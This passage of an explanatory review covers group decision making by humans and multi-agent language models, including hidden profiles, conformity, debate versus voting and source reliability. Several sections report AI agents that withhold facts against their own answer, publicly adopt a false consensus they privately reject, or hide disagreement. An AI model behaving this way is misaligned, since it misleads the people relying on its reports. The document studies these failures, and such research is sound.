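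If groups fail because private facts don't come up, they should do well once they have heard them all, but if people defend their first choice, hearing the facts may not be enough. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment designed to separate the effect of first preferences from that of social validation. Ninety students used partial information to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. They then read the record of an invented discussion that contained all the facts, and chose again.

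Candidate A was the best on the full information. For some students, the initial facts favoured C, while the facts that the invented colleagues confirmed favoured B. The researchers could therefore tell whether a student who chose wrongly was defending a first choice (C) or trusting what others had confirmed (B). They concluded that first preferences keep people from finding the best option even when nobody else confirms the facts behind those preferences. By comparing the results with those of real groups, they estimated that almost half of groups would fail even if their members exchanged every relevant fact.

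So human groups need to do more than share information. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) argues that groups can outperform their members on hidden profiles if they discuss the facts thoroughly and without bias, and then process them the same way.

### Hidden profiles for agents

To test agents, Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles. They wrote three themselves, adapted five from research on people and selected the other 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. They kept the generated tasks that GPT-4.1 agents got right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, without telling the agents that their facts differed. After discussion, 30.1% of the agents' answers were right, compared with 80.7% for single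 agents that had all the facts.

The researchers also gave three of the tasks, including the evacuation, to 96 people in groups of four. Here is how they compared with GPT-4.1 on those tasks:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | One member with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion helped both the people and the GPT-4.1 agents, but neither got close to the level of a single member with all the facts. People closed 54% of the gap and the agents closed 31%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the people had 15 minutes to chat and earned money for being right, while the agents' instructions limited each message to one or two sentences.

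More discussion did not reliably help. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 11% after five rounds to 23% after fifteen, but was 13% after twenty.

Larger groups gained less from talking. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four and less than one in groups of seven. The decline wasn't steady, since groups of six gained 20 points and groups of five only 6, and each of the larger sizes had just five tasks. Larger groups also had a harder job, because each agent had a private fact and the instructions for generating tasks required every private fact to be necessary. If each fact has an 80% chance of coming up, a group of three hears all of them 51% of the time and a group of seven 21% of the time. So the result doesn't show that adding an agent makes it harder to pool the same set of facts.

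### Making agents say what they know

The agents could have failed because they didn't share their facts or because they couldn't use them. Li and colleagues tested this on 18 of the tasks by changing how the groups communicated:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24% | 71% |
| Exchange, then decide | 80% | 73% |
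| Every agent states all its facts at the start | 93% | 98% |

When every agent had to state all its facts, the problem almost disappeared. The agents could combine the facts once they had them, so they had failed mainly because they didn't share them. In the human experiments, by contrast, people often kept their first choice even after learning everything. But the agents may have been less committed to a choice, because they shared the facts in the first round, before any of them had argued for an option. A closer comparison would have the agents argue for a choice before they received the other facts.

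In the exchange-then-decide procedure, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two facts that matter to the decision and giving one reason the leading option may be wrong. It then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Nobody tells the agents that they have different facts.

The procedure suits these tasks unusually well. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) reports that HiddenBench contains 250 shared facts and 253 private ones, so an agent typically knows about four shared facts and one private fact. It can state most of them in two rounds. The leading option is also usually wrong, and the private facts are often the reasons against it, so asking an agent for such a reason is close to asking for its private fact.

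The gain from 4% to 80% probably also looks larger than it is. In ordinary discussion, GPT-4.1 scored 32% on all the tasks with four agents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% on the whole benchmark. Both scored far lower on these 18 tasks, which suggests the sample was unusually hard or the discussions were set up differently. But even a rise from 32% to 80% would be large.

Instructions alone helped less. On the three tasks that people also did, GPT-4.1 agents reached 37% when told that their facts differed and 47% when told to share everything. The limit of one or two sentences may have made it hard for them to share everything.

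Adding dissenters had mixed effects. When one agent was told to oppose the others, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, but with three such agents it was 24%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 89% to 31% with a single dissenter. A dissenter can make the others produce evidence, but can also disrupt a group that was already sharing it. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that human groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal conflict. According to the paper, the benefit may be smaller when the shared facts are more misleading.

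### Newer models and confirmed facts

The models in HiddenBench date mostly from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones can fail the same way. Imel and colleagues ran the tasks with two small open models and the more recent DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The groups' majority votes were right in 24% to 32% of discussions, while the same models were right 62% to 90% of the time when given all the facts. In the DeepSeek discussions, agents stated only 1.7% of the private facts in full, though the true share is higher because this figure leaves out many paraphrases.

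The discussions may even have been harmful. A DeepSeek model that read the whole transcript chose correctly 26% of the time, compared with 36% for one that saw only the question and the options. A discussion of mostly shared facts can be worse than no information, because those facts point to the wrong answer.

When agents were asked to give their evidence before recommending anything, a small Llama model that read the resulting transcripts was right 31 percentage points more often. The same instruction had no detectable effect on Qwen.

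In a second experiment, Imel and colleagues tested whether models trust confirmed facts more. They wrote 60 decisions with 12 facts each. In one, a hospital must choose a supplier of scanners. Five facts favour the right supplier, three favour a rival and four are irrelevant. This time scripted agents stated every fact, and a model then decided from a list of the facts, each preceded by tags naming the agents who had stated it.

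When the misleading facts were tagged as shared and the helpful ones as private, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 73% of the time. Removing the tags raised its accuracy to 97% and that of the two smaller models by 13 and 14 points. Assigning the tags at random, without changing the order of the facts, raised the smaller models' accuracy by about as much, so the order can't explain the effect.

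This is good evidence that social validation affects models too, because removing the tags changes only how many agents seem to support each fact. In these tasks that number didn't indicate whether a fact was helpful, since the researchers had decided which agents got which facts. But trusting facts that several sources report is often sensible. When the shared facts were helpful and the private ones misleading, removing the tags lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11 points. The mistake is to treat agents that read the same document as independent sources.

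### Whether stronger models share more

Li and colleagues concluded that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicts how well a group of its copies pools information. In August 2026, Anthropic concluded instead that performance rises with a model's intelligence. It had groups of four agents choose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, and counted a run as successful if most of the group voted for the better option. In 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models succeeded 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

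The evidence for a general rise is weaker than that suggests, because it depends heavily on one model. Without Mythos 5, every group did worse than a coin toss. The results show that a very capable model can largely overcome the problem, but they don't show that each improvement in a model brings a similar gain.

Anthropic's experiment also compared models from only one company, while HiddenBench compared models from four. Within Google's Gemini 2.5 series, better models did score higher on HiddenBench, with Flash-Lite reaching 39%, Flash 55% and Pro 67%. OpenAI's models showed no such pattern, and the GPT-5 versions did little or no better than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

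Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, provide a wider comparison within one family, Alibaba's Qwen3, using the HiddenBench tasks:

| Model size, in billions of parameters | Groups after plain discussion | One agent with all the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 9% | 27% |
| 4 | 10% | 37% |
| 8 | 15% | 63% |
| 14 | 27% | 77% |
| 32 | 28% | 83% |

Larger models pooled information better, but their ability to use a complete set of facts improved much faster, so the gap between the two abilities grew from 18 points to 55. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters reached 47% in plain discussion, well above the larger Qwen3 model, so how a developer trains a model seems to matter as much as its size. *Proxifield* (Tambwekar, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also found that size helped in the newer Qwen3.5 family. It used a program to send each agent's message to the agents whose knowledge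 or plans seemed most relevant, and groups scored higher on HiddenBench when the model had 397 billion parameters than when it had 35 billion.

An experiment with nine models suggests why better reasoning doesn't always help. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often groups shared enough evidence to determine the answer, and how often the groups that did so answered correctly. A group's accuracy is roughly the product of these two rates. Models that reason before answering were better at using the evidence, but they tended to share facts that supported their own answer and withhold facts against it. The older and weaker GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion.

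For example, suppose a group shares enough evidence 60% of the time and, when it does, answers correctly 50% of the time. It is right in 30% of cases. A second group that shares enough evidence only 30% of the time, but then answers correctly 90% of the time, is right in 27% of cases, slightly fewer even though its members reason better. Turning reasoning off in the same model increased the gain from discussion, so the difference between models is less likely to have come only from their age or maker.

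Selective sharing by these agents resembles the human habit of defending a first choice. However, people in the experiment by Faulmüller and colleagues undervalued contrary facts they had just read, whereas these agents knew the contrary facts and didn't pass them on.

Differences between the tasks may also explain some of the disagreement. Most HiddenBench tasks have three options and require every private fact, while Anthropic's have two options, and Anthropic describes the private knowledge as decisive. If one or two facts are enough to change the decision, a model that volunteers them and explains why they matter could succeed, but still fail on a task that needs four facts together. Running Mythos 5 on HiddenBench with no limit on message length would show how much of its advantage comes from the model.

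### Steering the discussion

In *Consilience*, a separate controller decides who should speak next and about what. Each turn has four steps:

1. Every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is.
2. The controller works out how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, and whether the last message contained anything new.
3. It chooses a request, such as asking an agent to challenge the leading answer or to contribute a fact that nobody has mentioned.
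4. It sends requests about disagreement to the agent whose view differs most from the group's, and requests for facts to the agent that has spoken least.

On HiddenBench, groups under the best controller averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns. That controller followed fixed rules and did slightly better than one that used a language model to choose the requests. For 11 of the 12 models, the best version did at least as well as one agent with all the facts. The comparison between 83% and 26% isn't exact, because the scores for groups with a controller are all multiples of 1/45 and so probably cover only 45 of the 65 tasks, but that could hardly account for such a large difference.

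The method seems to work mainly by getting agents to share private facts. When Babu and colleagues removed one type of request at a time, accuracy fell most when agents that had said little were no longer asked for facts. Removing challenges to the leading answer had only a modest effect. The controller also asks for facts that nobody has shared, which tells agents that such facts may exist.

Before sending a request, the controller tries out every available type of request and estimates how much each would improve the discussion. A statistical check then limits how far its choice is likely to fall short of the best one, as judged by the controller's own measure of a good discussion. The check therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Trying the alternatives also takes extra computation, and the single agent with all the facts wasn't given a similar amount.

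Groups sometimes do better than a single agent that has all the facts. On a set of travel-planning tasks, single agents with all the facts were right 37% of the time, while groups that simply took turns reached 50% and the best steered groups 67%. A model may do better when it receives the facts a few at a time, with an explanation of each, than when it sees a long list at once.

### When there is too much to tell

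An agent with five facts can share them all, but one that has read a thousand pages has to choose what to pass on without knowing what the others need. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, studied two agents, one that knew an error code and one that had the manual. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the agents always found the right entry if the first agent began by sending the code. When the second agent had to choose what to send without knowing the code, they succeeded in 74 of 100 cases.

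When a compact code could fit the whole manual within the limit, asking first was unnecessary. But an agent that receives all of it may still be unable to use it reliably. With a manual of 1,024 entries, the receiving model answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and needed a larger allowance for reasoning to get all 25.

Sharing opinions can lose information that sharing facts would preserve. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Each correctly reports a 50% chance that the two match, and the agents can't work out the answer by averaging or weighting those reports. They can if they tell each other which connector was ordered and which arrived. In a larger version, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the facts gave it in all 60. Voting can lose the same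 information, even when the votes are weighted by confidence.

In real work, agents also have to notice the relevant facts before they can share them. *TeamGym* (2026) tests this by giving some teams the facts directly and others the legal, financial, medical or software documents that contain them.

Dividing information among agents can also help. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes a forecasting system that gives all agents some common evidence and each agent some of its own. The system's error, measured by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 13% lower than the best alternative's on one set of questions and 18% lower on another. Discussion lost most of its benefit when all the agents had the same evidence, because they then tended to follow one another.

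Those agents faced a different kind of problem from the village leaders. In a hidden profile, the shared facts always point to the wrong answer, and missing one fact can make a group fail. In most forecasting questions, the shared evidence is incomplete but not designed to mislead, so each extra fact can improve the forecast a little even if the group never discusses the others.

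## Conformity and premature agreement

Discussion can also lead a group away from a correct answer that some members already had. Members change their minds after hearing what the others think, and the group ends up more united but no more accurate. They may do this because they want the others to accept them, or because they take the others' answers as evidence of what is true. A remedy for one of these causes often has no effect on the other.

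### Asch's lines

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who did this alone made almost no mistakes. In the group version, each student sat near the end of a row of people secretly working for Asch, who all gave the same wrong answer aloud in 12 of the 18 rounds. The students agreed with them in about 37% of those rounds, although about a quarter never did.

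Some students who gave in later told Asch they had thought the majority must be right. Others said they had known the answer but hadn't wanted to stand out. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard called the first reason informational influence and the second normative influence, which are now the standard terms.

Variations on the experiment help separate the two reasons. Students who heard the others but wrote their own answers privately went along only about a third as often, so much of the original effect probably came from a wish to avoid disapproval. Deutsch and Gerard found that people who answered anonymously from separate booths still conformed somewhat, and conformed more when they had to judge the lines from memory. That looks like informational influence, because people whose own evidence is weaker have more reason to rely on other people's. A single ally who gave the right answer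 cut conformity by about three quarters, which fits either reason.

The effect has lasted. When Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment for a 2023 article, students gave the wrong answer in 33% of the crucial rounds, and in 25% when the researchers paid them for correct answers.

These experiments show that people will give up a correct answer under pressure, but they don't measure how often this makes real groups get the answer wrong. The majority in Asch's experiments were actors told to choose the wrong line, and seven people who judge the lines for themselves hardly ever agree on the same wrong one.

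### How sensible people can all follow a mistake

Taking other people's answers as evidence is usually reasonable, but it can mislead a whole group. Suppose an urn holds either two red balls and one blue, or two blue and one red, with equal probability. People take turns to draw a ball, look at it privately, put it back and announce which colour they think is more common. Each draw matches the more common colour two thirds of the time.

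1. The first person announces the colour they drew.
2. The second does the same. (If the two balls differ, the evidence is balanced, and we can assume that people then trust their own ball.)
3. If the first two both said red, the third should say red even after drawing blue, because two red balls outweigh one blue.
4. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have said red in any case, and so should also say red. The same goes for everyone after that.

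Economists call this an information cascade. The first two people both draw the misleading colour one time in nine and both draw the right one four times in nine. Otherwise their evidence cancels out, and the next two start from the same position as the first two. So one cascade in five is wrong, however many people join it. If 101 people wrote down their guesses before anyone spoke, their majority vote would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

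Everyone in this example reasons correctly, and nobody wants approval. Announcing guesses anonymously would help against normative influence but would not prevent the cascade. Collecting all the guesses before anyone hears another's would prevent it.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Jan Lorenz and three colleagues tested a milder kind of influence in 2011. They asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy, and paid them for accuracy. Each student answered every question five times. Between attempts, some saw nothing, some saw their group's average, and others saw every member's estimate. Students who saw either kind of information gave estimates that were closer together and became more confident, but their group's average got no closer to the truth.

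Simon Farrell replied that in the same data the individual students had become more accurate. Both sides were right, because of a simple identity:

average squared error of the members = squared error of the group's average + spread of the estimates

Suppose four people estimate a true value of 100 as 60, 80, 120 and 180. Their average is 110. If each moves halfway towards it, the estimates become 85, 95, 115 and 145. The members' average squared error falls from 2,200 to 625, but the group's average is still 110. If each instead moves nine tenths of the way, the estimates run from 105 to 117. The members now agree more closely, but they don't know that the true value lies outside their range. Lorenz's side called this collective tunnel vision.

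Later experiments found that influence can improve the average too. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that groups improved when every member had the same number of contacts, because people with better estimates changed them less. When one person was connected to everyone, the group moved towards that person's estimate, right or wrong. In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported that, in an experiment with 5,180 people in Buenos Aires, the average of just four small groups' agreed estimates was more accurate than the average of all the individual estimates. So influence helps when better-informed members keep their estimates or can explain them, and otherwise it mostly makes estimates more alike.

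### Groupthink

The best-known account of premature agreement is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis described in a 1972 book. Janis argued that close-knit groups of advisers value unity so much that members censor their own doubts and pressure anyone who disagrees. His main example was the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba that President Kennedy's advisers approved.

Experimental support for Janis's theory of groupthink is weak. By 1990 Won-Woo Park had found just 16 published empirical studies, which only partly supported the theory. None showed that cohesion by itself produces groupthink, although Janis considered it the most important condition. The case studies are also open to hindsight bias, because someone who knows that a decision ended in disaster can easily see suppressed doubts in the record. In 1998 Roderick Kramer used newly released documents to argue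 that Kennedy's political calculations explained the Bay of Pigs better than groupthink did. Groups do sometimes silence dissent, but Janis's full theory isn't needed to explain it.

### Debate among agents

Developers hoped that agents could avoid these problems by criticizing one another's reasoning. In a debate, agents first answer separately, then revise their answers over several rounds, and usually vote at the end. In each round, every agent receives the question, its own last answer, and the other agents' answers and reasoning, and all the agents reply at the same time.

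The separate first answers guard against the cascade in the urn example, because everyone commits to an answer before hearing anyone else's. The later rounds weaken that protection.

Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li measured the value of the later rounds in *Debate or Vote*. They gave five agents seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense, and compared debates with a vote on the first answers. These are the average scores:

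| Procedure | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each reads only some of the others, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| A central agent combines the answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

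On these averages, voting did better than every form of debate, which goes further than the usual summary that voting accounts for nearly all the gains of debate. Much of Qwen's gap comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate in which every agent reads all the others' responses scored 76%. Without arithmetic, Qwen's vote scored 73.2% and the same debate 73.4%, while Llama's vote still led by about two and a half points.

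### Why counting each other's votes doesn't help

*Debate or Vote* explains these results with a model in which an agent's belief works like a bag of counters. Suppose each of five agents starts with three counters for the right answer and two for a wrong one, giving it a 60% probability of answering correctly. After a round, each agent adds a counter for every answer it has seen, including its own. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the bag then holds six right counters out of ten, and the probability is still 60%. If all five answers are right, the probability rises to 80%, and if only one is right, it falls to 40%.

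In general, suppose an agent has n counters, a share p of them for the right answer. If c of the N answers it sees are right, its new belief is

(np + c) / (n + N)

When every agent has the same belief, c is Np on average. The expected new belief is then (np + Np)/(n + N), which equals p. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Debate can make the agents surer of a right or a wrong answer, but it does not make them more accurate on average.

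Even so, the group's vote can get worse. If five independent agents are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. If debate makes all five agree on every question without changing their individual accuracy, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Debate can therefore remove the benefit of voting even when it leaves the average agent unchanged. This probably explains part of the loss in arithmetic. But after five rounds the Qwen agents scored 67% on arithmetic, well below the 81% of a single agent, so their debates also seem to have done some harm that the model doesn't account for.

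The result depends on several assumptions, and changing any of them can give debate a direction:

- **Agents count answers and ignore arguments.** If a right answer comes with a proof that others can check, it should win more converts than a wrong one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the neutral result with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues. In their model, accuracy is expected to rise when the pool contains a response that fits the truth strongly enough.
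- **Every answer has the same weight.** *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that if agents also state their confidence, and tend to be more confident when they are right, expected accuracy rises.
- **All the agents start with the same belief.** If one agent is better than the others, each moves towards the average, so the best gets worse and the worst gets better.
- **Agents have no special skill at judging a debate.** *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training can supply one, by making an agent's private criticism of the discussion favour the truth.

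The first assumption is false for real models. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, removed parts of the messages that agents read. In a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, another agent's reasoning had over twice as much influence as its answer alone. But agents can also find bad arguments persuasive, so whether debate helps depends on how well they can tell good arguments from bad ones.

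*When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that real debates can depart from the neutral model. Debate helped more when some agent had proposed a correct answer that the vote missed. *Debate or Vote* also tested two ways to steer its debates. When agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, Qwen's two-round score rose to about 76%, almost as high as the plain vote. Locking in every correct answer raised it above 80%, but this requires knowing the correct answers in advance.

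### Counting changes from right to wrong

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had ten teams of three AI agents debate three sets of questions, with two rounds per debate. The teams were different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 cases, compared with a vote on the agents' first answers. Accuracy fell for all ten teams on common-sense questions, but for only four on school mathematics, where arguments are easier to check. Many of the differences were within the margin of error.

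More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, much as Asch's subjects conformed more when they had no ally. Promising the agents a payoff for correct answers did not help, though paying Franzen and Mader's students had helped somewhat.

GPT-4o-mini got about 75% of the common-sense questions right alone. If it changed its answers at random, about three quarters of the changes would be from a right answer, even without social pressure. The count of changes is therefore limited evidence of conformity, and a fair test would compare it with the changes agents make when they reconsider alone.

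*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added this control. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 difficult questions, and the researchers followed up 1,040 on which the agents disagreed. Each agent reconsidered its first answer under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their reasoning too. Agents reconsidering alone changed their answers 37% of the time. The researchers counted a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when alone but switched to another agent's after seeing the others' responses.

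| What changed the agent's answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to a different wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing their reasoning, after resisting the answers alone | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Following others was about as likely to help as to harm. After seeing the others' answers, 20% of the agents that were right and had kept their answer when alone switched to a wrong answer, and 19% of those that were wrong switched to the right one. But about half of the wrong agents had no correct answer to copy, and 38% of the rest were corrected. After allowing for how many agents supported each answer, wrong agents were about nine percentage points more likely to be corrected than right agents were to be misled.

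Reading one another's reasoning made individual agents slightly more accurate than reconsidering alone, but it didn't improve the group's decisions. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy rose from 37% to 42% when agents reconsidered alone and to 46% when they read one another's reasoning. Across all 4,900 questions, however, the majority answer was correct 77.35% of the time in both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the others' reasoning made the majority right on 107 more questions but wrong on another 107, and it used 57% more tokens.

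When the agents most likely to conform were told to think independently, they made fewer changes to their answers, both helpful and harmful, and accuracy did not detectably improve. The instruction could not have worked better, because it gave the agents no way to distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones.

### When agreement stops being evidence

Even if debate leaves accuracy unchanged, it can make the group's agreement a weaker sign that the answer is right. Batra and colleagues compared debates among three agents with the same agents reconsidering alone, using three models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. Debate was more accurate than the initial vote by 1.2 percentage points for two models and by 0.5 for the third, though the 0.5-point gain was statistically uncertain. But after debate, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3 to 7 percentage points more often than when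 they reconsidered alone.

The researchers expressed this as a number of independent voters. If ρ is the correlation between the agents in whether they are right, three agents are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0 they are worth three, and with ρ = 1 only one. After twelve rounds of debate, on questions where the agents had first disagreed, the three were worth between 1.02 and 1.07. Agents that reconsidered alone were worth between 1.7 and 2.1. (The latter figure is below three partly because copies of a model share errors before they exchange a word.)

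Most debates ended with the answer that had been ahead at the start. Groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous within three rounds settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. Someone who sees three agents agree after a debate should therefore give their agreement little more weight than a single opinion.

Mansuri and colleagues studied how a group recovers when its majority is wrong, using something close to Asch's comparison of spoken and written answers. In each round an agent posted a public answer, and in a separate query the same model answered privately. Their mathematical model uses three rates:

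- c is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority publicly states the majority's answer.
- a is how often its private answer then changes as well.
- γ is how much more often visible disagreement corrects an agent than misleads it.

If only a few agents are right, their share is multiplied each round by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, a group that hides 40% of its disagreement multiplies its correct minority by 1.16 each round, so the right answer spreads. If the group hides 70%, it multiplies that minority by 0.83 each round, and the right answer dies out. The right answer spreads only if the group hides less than γ/(γ + a) of its disagreement, or about 55%.

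Across nine language models, discussion generally helped less the further a group was above its tipping point. Agents hid more disagreement when told to value cohesion and less when told to be honest. Making agents always state the majority's answer almost eliminated the benefit of discussion, but making them always state their own answer helped only GPT-4o-mini. The three other language models in that test, including the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave much the same answers in public and in private. The tipping-point model doesn't account for new evidence, and it underestimated how often real groups recovered once someone shared a decisive fact.

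### A thousand agents and two letters

In August 2026 *Science Advances* published a study of AI agents that reach agreement on a question with no right answer. An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), describes the method. Half the agents in a group start with the opinion "k" and half with "z". The program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it a list of the others with their current opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agents have no memory and are not told to agree. The researchers avoided meaningful words because models strongly preferred "yes" to "no".

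Most models tended to choose whatever was more popular. If m is the lead of one option, as a share of the group, an agent chooses that option with probability

P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. With β = 3, an agent that sees 60% of the group supporting k (m = 0.2) chooses k about 77% of the time. If 80% support it, the agent chooses k 97% of the time. A small lead that arises by chance therefore tends to grow.

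A group of N agents agrees quickly only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β falls as the group grows, so groups above a certain size rarely reach agreement. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was above 1,000, the largest size tested. The evidence at 1,000 agents was thin in this earlier version, because the researchers did only one full run with GPT-4 Turbo and inferred Claude's limit from how strongly its agents followed the majority.

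These agents had nothing to base their choices on except the others' choices, so they lost nothing by following the majority. The experiment doesn't show that they would have followed a majority they had reason to think was wrong. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo said the results show "a basic ingredient" of coordination rather than an ability to work together on complex tasks. De Marzo also warned that agents that behave well individually can settle into bad collective states through conformity alone.

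### One source that lies

An agent that relies on others also has to decide whom to believe. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe except through reports from four scripted scouts. The reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could work this out because the liar's reports would eventually contradict the others'.

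As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Anthropic compared the models with a policy that averaged all reports and one that ignored the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models behaved less like the averaging policy and more like the one that ignored the liar.

More suspicion would have helped these agents, but it would hurt a group with a hidden profile, where a single member may have the decisive fact and the others need to believe it. Suppose that on 100 occasions one agent reports something that nobody else can confirm and that would change the decision, and that it is lying in 50 of them and telling the truth in the other 50. Changing the listener's general level of trust only replaces one kind of mistake with the other. A listener that believes every report accepts 50 lies, one that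 believes none rejects 50 truths, and one that believes a random half accepts 25 lies and rejects 25 truths, so each makes 50 mistakes.

The listener does better if it bases its trust on each source's record. Suppose it hears 50 lies and 50 truths, and others have already contradicted 80% of the liars but only 10% of the honest agents on facts that several of them could check. If the listener rejects reports only from the contradicted agents, it accepts 10 lies and rejects 5 truths, so it makes 15 mistakes instead of 50. It can also distinguish a report that conflicts with what others saw from one about something only the speaker saw, which is normal in a hidden profile and needn't arouse suspicion. But a careful liar would lie only about things that nobody else can check. Anthropic points out that human societies use courts, reputations and peer review to deal with this, and that agents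 don't yet have equivalents.

### Why agents give way

Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This could make a model agreeable towards other agents as well as users. Shehata and Li found that GPT-5.4 often reasoned validly and then gave the false consensus as its answer, which is the best evidence that some models go along without being convinced. The gap between GPT-4o-mini's public and private answers is further evidence of this. But Mansuri and colleagues found hardly any such gap in the three other models they tested for it, so agreeableness of this kind can't explain all the harm.

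Batra and colleagues also found evidence against a general tendency to defer. When they labelled another agent's response as a model's own earlier answer, the odds that the model chose it rose two- to fourfold. The models also gave more weight to a stated track record than to a professor's title. These results are consistent with agents treating messages as evidence, though not always sensibly.

Models seem to differ in how easily they are swayed by text that only looks like an argument. In one of Hao and colleagues' experiments, an agent read a wrong answer from another agent, on questions chosen because GPT-4o was easily misled on them. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 65% of the time when the other agent simply asserted that it was correct, and 78% when the other agent added text that resembled reasoning but did nothing to solve the problem. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adding such text lowered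 the rate from 24% to 12%. A plausible argument for the specific wrong answer persuaded all three models tested more than the text that only resembled reasoning.

Often the agents also have little reason to prefer their own answer. GPT-4o changed answers even when it reconsidered alone, which suggests that many of its first answers were close to guesses. An agent that is guessing should listen to others, but it may give them too much weight. Suppose there are two options, every agent is right 60% of the time, and one agent sees four others choose the option it rejected. If the four are independent, the odds are 3.4 to 1 in their favour, and the agent should switch. If they are copies that always agree with each other, they count as one opinion, and the odds are even.

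Much of the harm seems most likely to come from agents mistaking copied answers for independent evidence. This would explain why agents follow a majority whether it is right or wrong, and it fits the earlier finding that models decide better when nothing shows how many agents stated each fact. A more direct test would be to tell some agents that the others had all copied one answer. Those agents should then follow the majority less often if they weigh evidence properly, and just as often if they simply tend to agree.

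## Failing to give the best member enough weight

A group can share every fact and resist a false consensus, and still do worse than its best member because it counts that member's opinion the same as everyone else's. To avoid this, the group has to find out who its expert is and then give the expert's judgment more weight. It can fail at either step, and the remedies differ. Publishing everyone's past scores helps a group that doesn't know who its expert is, but not one that knows and still gives everyone's opinion equal weight.

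### Finding the expert and using the expert

People usually judge who knows most by reputation and stereotypes at first, then revise their opinion as they watch one another work. Grant and Baumann (2006) reviewed research on this in *Leveraging project team expertise for better project solutions*. Groups that recognize their expert tend to perform better, probably in part because they give the expert's information more weight. Grant and Baumann expected choosing the wrong person to do harm, because the group would overrate that person and underrate the real expert. The few experiments they found on recognizing expertise and sharing information had not tested this.

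Knowing who its best member is can even hurt a group that can't act on that knowledge. In *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024), groups did worse when they learned how well each member had performed and the worst performer then got the power to decide. Giving that member the power without the performance feedback did not have the same effect.

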